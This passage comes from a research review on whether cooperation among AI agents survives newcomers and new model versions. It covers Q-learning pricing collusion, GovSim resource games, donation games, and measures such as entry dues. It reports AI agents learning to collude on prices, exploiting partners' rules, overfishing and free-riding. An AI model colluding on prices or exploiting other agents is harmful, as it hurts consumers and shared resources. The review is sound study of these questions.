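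The algorithms' memory, though small, was large enough to hold a punishment rule that they didn't learn, so its size doesn't explain this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two punishment rules by hand in the same 225-situation format, and both worked as intended. One punished a price cut for as long as it lasted and then forgave it, while the other punished forever.

### The deviation that pays

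The strongest evidence is that when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to cut its price for one period, the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, in discounted terms, the seller gained 0.035 in that period and lost 0.208 afterwards. The net loss of 0.173 was about 3% of the total it would otherwise have earned, close to Calvano and colleagues' figure.

In this test, however, the forced seller immediately returns to its learned rule and joins the price war. A seller that knew its partner's rule could choose a better price at every later step. With the partner's rule fixed, finding the best plan is an ordinary optimisation problem with 225 situations, and the researchers solved it exactly for all 2,048 algorithms. The best plan raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average, 16.2% for the median algorithm and 94% at most. Only 124 algorithms were already playing a best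 response to their partner, and both algorithms were doing so in only one pair.

The partner's retaliation does little to protect it. If both sellers charge 1.78, one that undercuts a rival that never responds gains about 10% per period. Against a partner that does respond, the average gain is higher, at 17.5%. Some of the best plans therefore probably use the partner's reactions to push its price up at convenient times, although unequal prices within pairs could explain part of the difference.

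The outcome for a resident pricing algorithm thus depends heavily on the type of newcomer. If the newcomer is another Q-learning algorithm from a separate run and neither is still learning, the high prices mostly disappear, even though neither was optimised to exploit the other. If both keep learning, they can build a new convention, but only after a long period of lower profits. A newcomer that can work out the resident's rule and optimise against it has no reason to keep the convention unchanged. The resident's price war would seem a credible threat to a seller that tried a single price cut and then returned to the old price, but not to one that planned several moves ahead.

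Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, saw very little scope for exploiting the finished algorithms. They reported that both algorithms were playing a best response, at least on-path, in about half of their sessions, and that the average algorithm lost only 0.2% by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this calculation allowed only one price change at a time and checked only on-path situations. If so, it could miss a plan whose first step loses money under the old rule but whose later, better choices make up the loss. This is their reading of the procedure, though, and if Calvano and colleagues did compute full best responses, the two results conflict.

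Differences in training may also matter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they retrained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule and no restarts, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. The gain therefore doesn't come only from unfinished training, but five pairs are too few to estimate its usual size.

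### Why the off-path estimates are poor

Q-learning improves its estimate of a price's value in a given situation only when the algorithm tries that price in that situation. In Calvano and colleagues' main case, random exploration alone tests each estimate about 20 times, but their exploration schedule implies that 95% of these tests happen in the first 250,000 periods, when the rival still charges a random price more than a third of the time. The algorithm therefore learns much of its off-path behaviour against a rival that behaves quite differently from the one it ends up with. Situations that usually arise as prices return to a high level come up more often and later in training, which may be why pairs recover so reliably.

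Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this explanation by giving the algorithms more prices to choose from but no more training. The average on the price scale was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, and 0.23 with 200. As they had predicted, spreading the same amount of exploration over more situations weakened coordination.

The trained pairs appear to be in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which neither seller tests its beliefs about what would happen if it deviated. Exploration could test those beliefs, as newcomers and errors can in a population, but the standard training schedule removes it. After that, prices stay high mainly because neither seller tries the profitable deviations.

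### The case for genuine collusion

There is also good evidence for the opposing view. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which algorithms charge high prices only because they have missed a chance to earn more. Its simulations had two sellers of identical products, which cost 1 to make, and buyers who would pay up to 2. The algorithms either explored at random or started with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high. The second kind keeps trying new prices because each one earns less than estimated, and it stops when its estimates have fallen to realistic values.

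Algorithms with inflated starting estimates settled on high prices even when they had no memory or put little weight on future profits (low δ), so punishment couldn't have been the reason. Algorithms that explored at random behaved as theory predicts. Without memory, they almost always charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With memory, they charged competitive prices when δ was low and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when δ was high enough. Forced price cuts led to punishment only where punishment could have sustained the high prices.

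The high prices depend on memory and patience, which would be hard to explain if they were merely a failure to optimise. The rival's response must have affected what the algorithms learned. This is compatible with the later finding that the finished rules can be exploited, because a seller can learn from a price war to avoid simple price cuts without being deterred from every plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this and call the deterrence incomplete.

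Calvano and colleagues also answer the objection about price rises, which Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin raised before Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their test. Calvano and colleagues still count the behaviour as genuine collusion because grim trigger punishes price rises too. But they admit it's puzzling that algorithms would learn this by trial and error.

Both sides rely mostly on very small learners. An algorithm that stores what it learns in a table with 225 rows treats prices of 1.78 and 1.82 as unrelated, so it can't apply what it learns about one to the other. Neural networks generalise across similar situations and might learn a punishment that works on more than one partner, or they might overfit in a different way. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Kevin Frick in which a more advanced algorithm learns genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning, but faster learning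 isn't evidence that the result transfers to new partners.

Even Q-learning sellers may find it harder to collude when their learning settings differ. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) point out in *Beyond Human Intervention* that earlier studies gave both sellers the same settings. They report that when the settings differ, it's difficult to reach an outcome in which everyone earns more than the competitive profit, although sellers that also learn to model their rivals can overcome this.

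In one of their 2020 experiments, Calvano and colleagues trained algorithms with a changing set of rivals by letting an extra seller enter and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. This damaged collusion more than any of their other variations. The profit gain fell below 60%, both sides played a best response on-path in fewer than 10% of sessions, and punishments became so mild that price cuts were often profitable. The extra seller learned alongside the others and kept coming back, so it wasn't a new partner. The larger table also made learning harder, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from turnover.

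### Other conventions that agents learn together

Marc Lanctot and colleagues showed in 2017 that agents trained together by reinforcement learning commonly overfit to one another's behaviour. Pricing algorithms are one example of this problem. To measure it, researchers train several groups separately, swap their members and calculate the share of reward lost. By this measure, algorithms that had not trained together lost 80% of their coordination in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study. Eschenbaum and colleagues found a loss of 72% when the new rival also had different production costs from the old one.

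Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a stranger at the first meeting. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated it in 2020 with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. But nothing distinguishes the nine from one another, so agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. If both chose the tenth lever, they would get 0.9.

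Other-play, a method from Hu and colleagues, shuffles the interchangeable options for an agent's partner during training. The agent can't rely on an arbitrary choice, so it learns to pull the tenth lever. This solves the problem of choosing among equally good conventions, as long as the strangers recognise the same options as interchangeable. The method doesn't address temptation, because nobody gains by pulling the wrong lever.

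When agents disagree about which convention is fair, effective punishments can make matters worse. Julian Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 and called it normative disagreement. Suppose two agents can divide their gains 4 to 1 or 2 to 2, and both get nothing unless they settle on the same division. One has learned to maximise the total and insists on 4 to 1, while the other has learned to equalise payoffs and insists on 2 to 2. Each treats the other's proposal as a defection and retaliates, so both end with 0, which is worse for both than either division. Unlike the pricing algorithms, these agents have learned a punishment that works on new partners, but they use it against a partner that was trying to cooperate.

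Stastny and colleagues found that agents able to follow more than one norm cooperated more often. But an agent that will accept several divisions gives its partner a reason to hold out for the one the partner prefers. They concluded that some trade-off between cooperating widely and resisting exploitation is unavoidable.

Melting Pot, a set of test games that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, routinely tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Researchers train a group of agents in a game and then mix them with agents they have never met. In some tests the trained agents are the majority, which shows how residents cope with newcomers. In others they are the minority, which shows how newcomers fit in with residents. The score is the trained agents' average reward, so when the strangers are cooperative, a group that always cooperates can do as well as a group that retaliates.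 A good score is therefore evidence about punishment only if some of the strangers try to take advantage.

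## What happens when newcomers or new versions join language-model agents?

Unlike pricing algorithms, language-model agents can explain their convention to a newcomer and object when the newcomer breaks it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether this is enough to protect a group from a greedy newcomer. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, but this still appears to be the most direct test of how a newcomer affects a group of language-model agents.

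### A greedy newcomer at the lake

The simulation, GovSim, normally has five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, learn what everyone else caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. From a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons every month, and the stock will grow back to 100 tons each time. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river, use the same arithmetic.

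An agent that overfishes gains immediately, while the whole group bears the loss later. If the others overfish in return, they empty the lake sooner. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, four residents take 10 tons each, and a newcomer takes 30. The remaining 30 tons grow back to 60, but the group will try to take 70 the next month, which will empty the lake. The residents could keep the lake full by cutting their catches to 5 tons each, but the newcomer would then take six times as much as each of them. Talking is the only response that might stop the newcomer without hurting the group.

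To test the effect of a newcomer, Piatti and colleagues let four agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o manage the resource for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen the history. Its instructions described an agent that wanted to expand its business, knew little about the village's traditions, didn't mind if the fish ran out and was willing to break rules. The table compares these groups with ordinary groups of five GPT-4o agents. The pollution figures with a newcomer are derived from the overall averages.

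| | Lasted 12 months, no newcomer | Lasted 12 months, with newcomer | Average months, no newcomer | Average months, with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fishery** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12 | 12 |
| **Pasture** | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| **Pollution** | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9.2 | about 3.4 |
| **All versions** | 53.3% | 33.3% | 9.3 | 6.6 |

The average amount that each agent collected over a run also fell, from 66.0 units to 34.8, and the agents shared it less equally.

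The fall in the survival rate comes from only three runs. With 15 runs in each condition, a gap at least this large would appear almost half the time even if the newcomer had no effect. All three were in the pasture and pollution versions, where GPT-4o often failed without a newcomer. In the fishery, where GPT-4o always cooperated, every group survived. The drop in survival time is harder to dismiss, since the pollution groups lasted less than half as long and failed at about the time the newcomer arrived. A newcomer may therefore do the most harm where the residents' convention is already weak, though five runs per version are too few to be sure.

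The reported gains are hard to interpret. Agents that empty the whole resource in the first month collect 20 units each, yet the paper reports an average of 11.5 for the pasture groups with a newcomer, all of which exhausted the pasture. Five agents averaging 11.5 would have taken fewer than 60 of the 100 units, so the figure probably leaves out part of what they took. In the fishery, the paper compares the newcomer groups' gain of 81.0 with 108.8, which is the score of a different model, GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average without the newcomer was 71.4, so its groups collected more with the newcomer. GPT-4o agents normally fished well below the sustainable maximum of 120 tons each over the year, so a greedy agent could take more without emptying the lake.

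### Greed and ignorance arrived together

The newcomer differed from the residents in two ways. Its goal was to maximise its own profit, and it had no information about what the group had agreed. Piatti and colleagues did not test these differences separately. They also told the residents, but not the comparison groups, to care about their village and its people. This may have made the residents more cooperative and hidden some of the damage from the newcomer.

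It matters whether a newcomer is greedy or ignorant, because an ignorant one needs an explanation, while a greedy one will listen only if ignoring the others has consequences. In a successful run the paper describes, the newcomer took a large share in its first month and reduced it after the residents talked to it. An ignorant agent would behave this way, but so would a greedy one that realised it would earn more if the lake lasted. A general tendency in GPT-4o to agree with others may also have outweighed its instructions.

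The residents could rely on little besides persuasion. Piatti and colleagues classified what agents said in ordinary runs and found that more than half of it was negotiation, while only about 1% fell into a category covering both punishments and excuses. Persuasion clearly helped in these runs, since agents that couldn't talk overused the resource much more often.

### Weak models among strong ones

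Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated GovSim's main fishery experiments and confirmed which models could sustain the fish stock. They did not repeat the newcomer test, but they mixed models of different ability from the start of a run. When every agent used DeepSeek-V3, the fish stock lasted all 12 months, whereas GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake almost immediately.

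| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| **4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini** | 3 of 3 | 12 |
| **3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini** | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
| **2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini** | None | 1.0 |
| **1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini** | None | 1.3 |
| **4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini** | None | 3.7 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents, which had not been told to be greedy, overfished in the first month, before anyone could talk, and cut back after the DeepSeek-V3 agents proposed a limit. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons explained that it had hoped to get ahead, then agreed to take 10 if the others did the same. Explanation can therefore correct an honest mistake if the first month's overfishing leaves enough fish for the correction to matter.

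The outcome also depended on which model made up the majority. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the lake as reliably as groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents, but four GPT-4-turbo agents failed in every run with one GPT-4o-mini agent. Testing each model on its own would not have revealed this difference. The experiment does not show how an experienced group would have coped, because it had few runs and the weaker agents had no established convention to join.

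Later studies have run GovSim with newer models but have generally used the same model for every agent in a group. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, does this so that differences in ability can't create leaders or let some agents exploit others. This control also excludes the differences that matter when a new version joins.

### Half the agents replaced every generation

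In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied regular turnover, which they present as an idealised model of AI companies releasing successive versions. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play for 12 rounds. In each round the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't return a gift directly, and a donor benefits only if other agents later reward its generosity.

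Before giving, an agent sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This lets it distinguish an agent that gave little because it was selfish from one that gave little to a selfish partner. After the game, the six agents with the most resources stay and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own modified versions of the strategies. This continues for ten generations.

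Small differences in generosity have large effects in this game, because recipients can pass on what they receive. If every agent always gave 44% of its resources, the average agent would end with about 240 units, but at 54% it would end with about 550. The maximum is 30,720 units, which would require every agent to always give everything.

The three models that Vallinder and Hughes tested behaved very differently. Groups running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to become more generous over the generations, and the best groups averaged thousands of units. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined slightly from a very low level. Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change this pattern.

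Runs of the same model also diverged, with cooperation taking hold in three of the five Claude runs and failing in two. The first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failed ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails if it starts below some threshold. The results fit this explanation, but with five runs, the two least generous groups would be the two that failed one time in ten even if initial generosity had no effect.

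New agents in this experiment could read how residents would treat a defector, which a record of cooperation doesn't show. For instance, one Claude strategy from the tenth generation specified a lower gift for any recipient that had given less than 24% in the previous round.

In a variant, agents could also spend resources to take away twice as much from their partner. Claude groups did better on average with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in about 14% and ended up much poorer. Claude's rare use of the option is consistent with an effective threat, but results varied a lot between Claude runs, and the experiment doesn't show whether the threat caused the improvement.

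### Did the newcomers bring the change with them?

Cooperation might rise because generous agents earn more and survive, or because new agents are more generous than the agents they learn from. If newcomers gave 5 percentage points more than the survivors, replacing half the group would raise the average by 2.5 points per generation, even if survival were random. In the best run of each model, Vallinder and Hughes found that new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents gave less. In a shorter version of the paper with the same title, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) also report that more generous Claude agents were more likely to survive, so both processes may have contributed.

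Vallinder and Hughes note that their design can't rule out such a bias. They suggest measuring how new agents behave when the rest of the population stays fixed. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) instead adds a neutral condition, without selection, to its experiment. If strategies still shift in one direction under that condition, the cause must be how the model rewrites them.

The bias matters for version changes because they can bring in many newcomers at once. Replacing half a population introduces a larger group than most models in Ashery and colleagues' experiments needed to overturn a convention. If a new model tends to make every strategy it inherits more selfish, good advice from its predecessors may only delay the decline in cooperation.

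The experiment doesn't test this, however, because the newcomers in each run used the same base model as the residents. They had new strategies but the same underlying tendencies, so the change was more like rewriting the prompts of half the agents than replacing their model.

### Comparing a model with its successor

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared successive models by repeating, with four newer models, an experiment that Willis and colleagues had run on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into computer programs, which played one another for 1,000 rounds.

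The results feed into a simulated population of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. At each step, one agent is copied, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces another agent. This continues until all 12 share one attitude. The population starts either evenly divided or with eight aggressive agents. In half the conditions, each move has a 10% chance of being reversed. The table shows how often the population became entirely aggressive when the models received the plainest prompt.

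| | Even start | Even start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **GPT-4o** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| **Chance alone** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

With an even start and no errors, the two Claude models were almost indistinguishable. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that their basic tendency to cooperate persisted between versions. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies resisted aggression better than GPT-4o's, although comparing a small model with a full-sized one is not ideal.

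Claude's results in the other columns are less reassuring. When aggressive agents started in the majority, the newer model's strategies resisted them much better than the older model's if there were no errors, but much worse if there were. The earlier study probably ran only 100 simulations per condition, compared with 500 in the new one, but differences of 24 and 19 points are still too large to be simulation noise. They could be partly due to chance in which strategies each model wrote, since each wrote only one set per prompt. Still, an operator that tested the two versions only under the easiest conditions would have found no difference.

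Averaged over all three prompts, errors reduced the share of cooperative outcomes by about 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that the newer model is more robust to errors, though Zúñiga Bolívar found that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Prompts mattered even more than versions in one comparison. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 first criticised and revised its own strategies, an aggressive majority took over in 59% of simulations without errors, up from 12%. The label "aggressive" is misleading here because the revised aggressive strategies cooperated often enough to earn an average of 2.4 points per round against one another, compared with 1.0 for the originals and 3 for full cooperation. Their takeovers therefore did much less harm. The attitudes' payoffs also differed so little that selection was weak, and the 59% takeover rate was close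 to the 67% expected by chance.

A company's earlier models may also be a poor guide to its later ones. GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. The experiments used different games, so the difference in cooperation may not be due to the models. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites later work by Willis and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of agents that learn from one another and found that newer models made outcomes worse. Nobody has yet established whether population size, the way strategies spread or something else explains the conflicting results.

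Each of these populations contained strategies from a single model, so the study shows what a population might look like after every agent has changed version, but not what happens while old and new versions interact.

### Starting norms and the model behind them

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that a norm inherited by a new version would not matter more than the model itself. In the paper's simulation, agents fish from a shared lake without knowing the formula that links effort to catches. They can pay to punish one another, see how well some of the others are doing, and vote on a norm that everyone then receives in writing. Each agent starts with either an altruistic norm, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible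 while fish are abundant.

When fish reproduced quickly, the model explained about 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, while the mix of starting norms explained only 2%. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30 rounds, whatever norm they started with. When fish reproduced slowly, groups running the larger models lasted longer with altruistic norms, but groups running smaller models failed early with either kind of norm. A written norm therefore seems to be weak protection against a change of model, though each run had a fixed population and only one model. Gupta and colleagues leave turnover to future work.

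Altruistic norms sometimes did harm. When fish were plentiful, some groups of smaller models caught so little that agents starved. A newcomer that broke such a convention could help the residents. This may have happened in the GovSim fishery, where catches were higher with a greedy newcomer.

Gupta and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds if they could neither vote nor see how others were doing, 18 if they could only see others' results, and 27 if they could only vote. Groups that started with selfish norms lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. The researchers suggest that learning from others made these groups less stable because agents imitated short-term winners. A greedy newcomer would appear successful until the lake ran low, so a group that copies success may be especially vulnerable to such a newcomer. Voting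 also gives a group a written rule that it can show the newcomer.

### Does more reasoning help?

Newer models often reason at length before answering, but it's unclear whether this makes them better partners. In the 2025 paper *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 struggled to cooperate in a public goods game, while some conventional models sustained high contributions. The reasoning models free-rode even though agents could pay to reward or punish one another.

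DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, yet it sustained the fish stock longest in Gupta and colleagues' simulation when fish were plentiful. The difference between the games may explain this. A free-rider in a public goods game keeps its own contribution and still benefits from everyone else's. An agent that overfishes soon faces an empty lake, so even a selfish agent that thinks ahead has a reason to hold back. If this is right, replacing a conventional model with a reasoning one could strengthen a convention where defection soon hurts the defector, and weaken it where only punishment makes defection unprofitable. No experiment has tested this by adding reasoning models to an established group.

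### Agents that write their own laws

A group that expects new members could put its convention into rules that don't depend on what each agent remembers. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a version of GovSim in which agents write laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member.

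Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and had to leave permanently if it couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings. When the lake could feed all five agents, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, laws made almost no difference, with 2.5% of groups succeeding compared with none.

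The agents proposed suitable laws but voted them down. Under majority voting, about 17% of proposed laws would have expelled a member named in the preview, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Laws whose expulsion clause had not yet taken effect passed more often. To test whether the preview caused this, Rehm had agents vote on two versions of the same law. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. The gap remained when voters saw the full program, even though most described the expulsion in their own words.

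An expulsion clause that takes effect only in a crisis is an off-path instruction, so the result suggests that agents accept harsh punishments more readily before there is anyone to punish. That could help a group adopt a deterrent early. It also means that a vote held before a crisis is poor evidence of whether members would support the punishment once they knew who would suffer it. In seven of the eight models, agents were also less willing to support their own proposal when the preview showed that it would expel them instead of somebody else.

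Giving the agents extended reasoning raised the success rate under severe scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all eleven successful groups expelled members. A shared reserve of 100 units also raised the rate to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five agents. A convention may therefore survive scarcity with fewer members or with all of them, depending on the resources available to the group.

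A law written in code would still apply if a new model replaced the agents that wrote it. Drift could not remove it the way it might remove agents' willingness to retaliate. But the new agents could vote, and replacing three of the five would give the new version a majority. Rehm's experiments cover removing members but not adding new ones, so they don't show whether newcomers would respect the laws or rewrite them.

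### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment yet seems to have let a mixed population of language-model agents settle into cooperation and then replaced some of them with a newer model. Existing studies either add newcomers that run the same model as the residents or compare old and new models in separate populations.

A suitable experiment could start with 20 agents from two or three companies, playing a game that rewards defection in the short term. Once cooperation was steady, the researchers would replace 5%, 25% or 50% of the agents. The replacements would be fresh copies of the old models in one condition, newer models without the history in another, and newer models with their predecessors' notes in a third. The first condition would show how much damage comes from losing experience alone. None of these replacements would be instructed to be greedy, but a separate set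 of runs could add that instruction to measure the effect of greed separately.

The researchers would also need to test how agents respond to defection, since average payoffs wouldn't show whether agents had stopped retaliating. Before and after the replacement, they could copy the population and have a scripted agent defect once against the copies, so that the test doesn't affect the main run. A second replacement, with a version more willing to defect, would show whether the first had made the group more vulnerable to defectors.

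Such an experiment would need far more runs than previous ones. About 95 runs in each condition, compared with the 15 in the GovSim newcomer test, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 53% to 33%.

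## How can new agents be admitted without losing cooperation?

Until somebody runs that experiment, operators have to choose among measures that researchers have studied separately. Newcomers can undermine cooperation in several ways, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent the others.

| What goes wrong | Possible measure | Evidence so far | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents defect and return under new names | Entry dues or lasting identities | Mathematical proof | Honest newcomers pay the dues too |
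| Newcomers and residents don't know what to expect of each other | Slow entry with a record of past play | Experiments with people | The record may not show how residents punish |
| Defecting pays, whatever the partner does | Mediators or contracts | Games among six language models | Somebody has to enforce them |
| Rule-breakers stay in the group | Reports and removal | Simulations with language models | False reports |
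| Residents stop retaliating | A reserve of agents that never change | Mathematical models | Somebody has to maintain the reserve |
| A new version responds badly to a defection | Tests before release | Little direct evidence | Testers can't try every situation |

### Why strangers have to pay dues

Among strangers, a bad record deters defection only if the defector can't discard it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when defectors can. They describe a woman who invented an illness to win sympathy in an online support group. Each time the members found her out, she joined another group.

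In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma and see everything their partner has done under its current name. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. If names are permanent, cooperation stays close to 100% when players follow a mild rule of cooperating with newcomers and defecting only against a player that broke the rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, this rule fails, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Players could deter defection by all defecting for ever after anyone defects, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

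Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay dues, meaning that newcomers must cooperate with residents even though residents sometimes defect against them. Dues take many forms in practice. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but ship to an established buyer immediately.

Suppose agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each has a 10% chance of leaving after every round. A resident that defects gains 1 point immediately and has a 90% chance of still being there for the next round. To deter this, being a newcomer for that round must be worse than being a resident by 1/0.9, or about 1.1 points. Residents create this gap by defecting in about 40% of their meetings with newcomers. These dues reduce the average agent's total from 20 points to 19.3. An agent that defects in every round and keeps changing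 its name also ends with 19.3, so it gains nothing. Without dues, it would get 30.

Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium can do appreciably better than one in which newcomers give up points to residents. Residents must earn enough more than newcomers that they have no reason to start again under a new name, and transferring points from newcomers to residents is the most efficient way to create that difference. With their payoffs (b = 2 and c = 1), the unavoidable loss is α/(2 − α) of the gains from cooperation, where α is the share of players replaced each round. The loss is about 5% when α is 10% and nearly 18% when α approaches 30%, the highest rate their proof covers.

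Waiving newcomers' dues after any round without a defection would seem fairer, since nobody has misbehaved, but residents could hardly ever do it in a large population. With 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, only about one round in 23,000 has no defection.

Probation, in which newcomers start with low-stakes dealings, is less efficient than dues because residents lose points too. In the example, if residents and newcomers deter name changes by both withholding help in some of their meetings, the average agent loses about 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 under dues. Probation may still be worthwhile if some newcomers would do serious damage whether or not they gained from it.

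### Fees, permanent names and copied agents

An entry fee works like dues, but the money goes to somebody, so the group as a whole loses nothing. The right amount is hard to choose. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, wealthy players value money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. With the example's payoffs and 10% turnover, a fee large enough to deter a wealthy player is worth about 111 points to a poor one. A poor player stays out because it expects to earn only 10 points in its lifetime.

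"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one identifier for each community, and members defect against anyone who doesn't use one. Members needn't reveal who they are, because a cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify an identifier without seeing it. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without requiring dues from newcomers.

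Reputation is harder to track for AI agents because one operator can run thousands of copies. If every copy had its own identifier, the operator could retire any copy with a bad record and start another with a clean one. If all the copies shared one identifier, every copy's mistakes would count against it. With 100 copies that each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, a rule that punished the identifier for any defection would punish it in most rounds, so partners would have to respond to the rate of defection instead.

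Operators can also keep an agent's name and change the model behind it. The new model then inherits the old one's good record and avoids the dues imposed on newcomers. An identifier for AI agents would therefore need to show which version is running. But if every update returned an agent to newcomer status, operators would have a reason to delay or hide updates.

### Slow entry with knowledge of the past

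Honest newcomers can also disrupt cooperation if nobody knows what to expect from them. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) tested whether a group can avoid this by growing slowly. Participants each chose a number from 1 to 7 and were paid according to their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each received $0.90 if all chose 7 and $0.30 if all chose 1, but a person who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost $0.30. Nobody gains by choosing a lower number than the others, but one member who doubts the others and chooses a low number reduces everyone's payment.

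Earlier experiments had shown that larger groups fail quickly. By the fifth round, everyone was choosing 7 in 86% of 37 pairs but in only 18% of 27 groups of three. This happened in none of the 24 groups with six or more members, and in 22 of those groups the lowest choice was 1.

Weber compared groups that had 12 members from the start with groups that grew from two members to 12 over 22 rounds. Everyone knew in advance when each person would join. In some sessions, newcomers saw the lowest choice anyone had made in each earlier round. In others, they waited in a separate room and knew nothing about earlier rounds. Neither the groups that started with 12 members nor those with uninformed newcomers settled above the lowest possible choice. Several groups with informed newcomers did better, and some reached 7, although coordination eventually collapsed in many of them.

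Weber explains the difference with a model of players' uncertainty. An uninformed newcomer makes all players less certain, including residents who know the history, because they can't tell what the newcomer will do. Newcomers had to see the record, and residents had to know that they had seen it.

For AI systems, this suggests releasing a new version in stages and giving it a record that the residents know it has. The comparison is imperfect because a version change replaces agents in a group that is already large. The record also matters less when agents can gain by defecting. Weber's newcomers only needed to know what everyone normally did, but newcomers to the donation game also need to know what happens after a defection. Enforcing harmless rules is one way to show newcomers this.

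Admitting new agents in stages also lets an operator compare scores while the new agents are still few. In the earlier example, half the residents had stopped retaliating and the new version always defected. When the new version made up 40% of the population, it scored slightly higher than the residents. At 10%, it averages 14.9 points and the residents 17.5. An operator who compared scores at this stage would also see that the residents had lost 2.5 points since the new version arrived.

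Members may also manage entry by choosing their partners. In experiments that Riedl describes, participants played a game of the same kind but could decide whom to interact with. Groups of every size tested reached the best outcome, and total payoffs were 40% to 60% higher than when participants couldn't choose. Participants who chose high numbers excluded those who chose low ones, and the excluded participants learned to choose higher numbers because the exclusion depended on behaviour they could change.

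### Mediators and contracts

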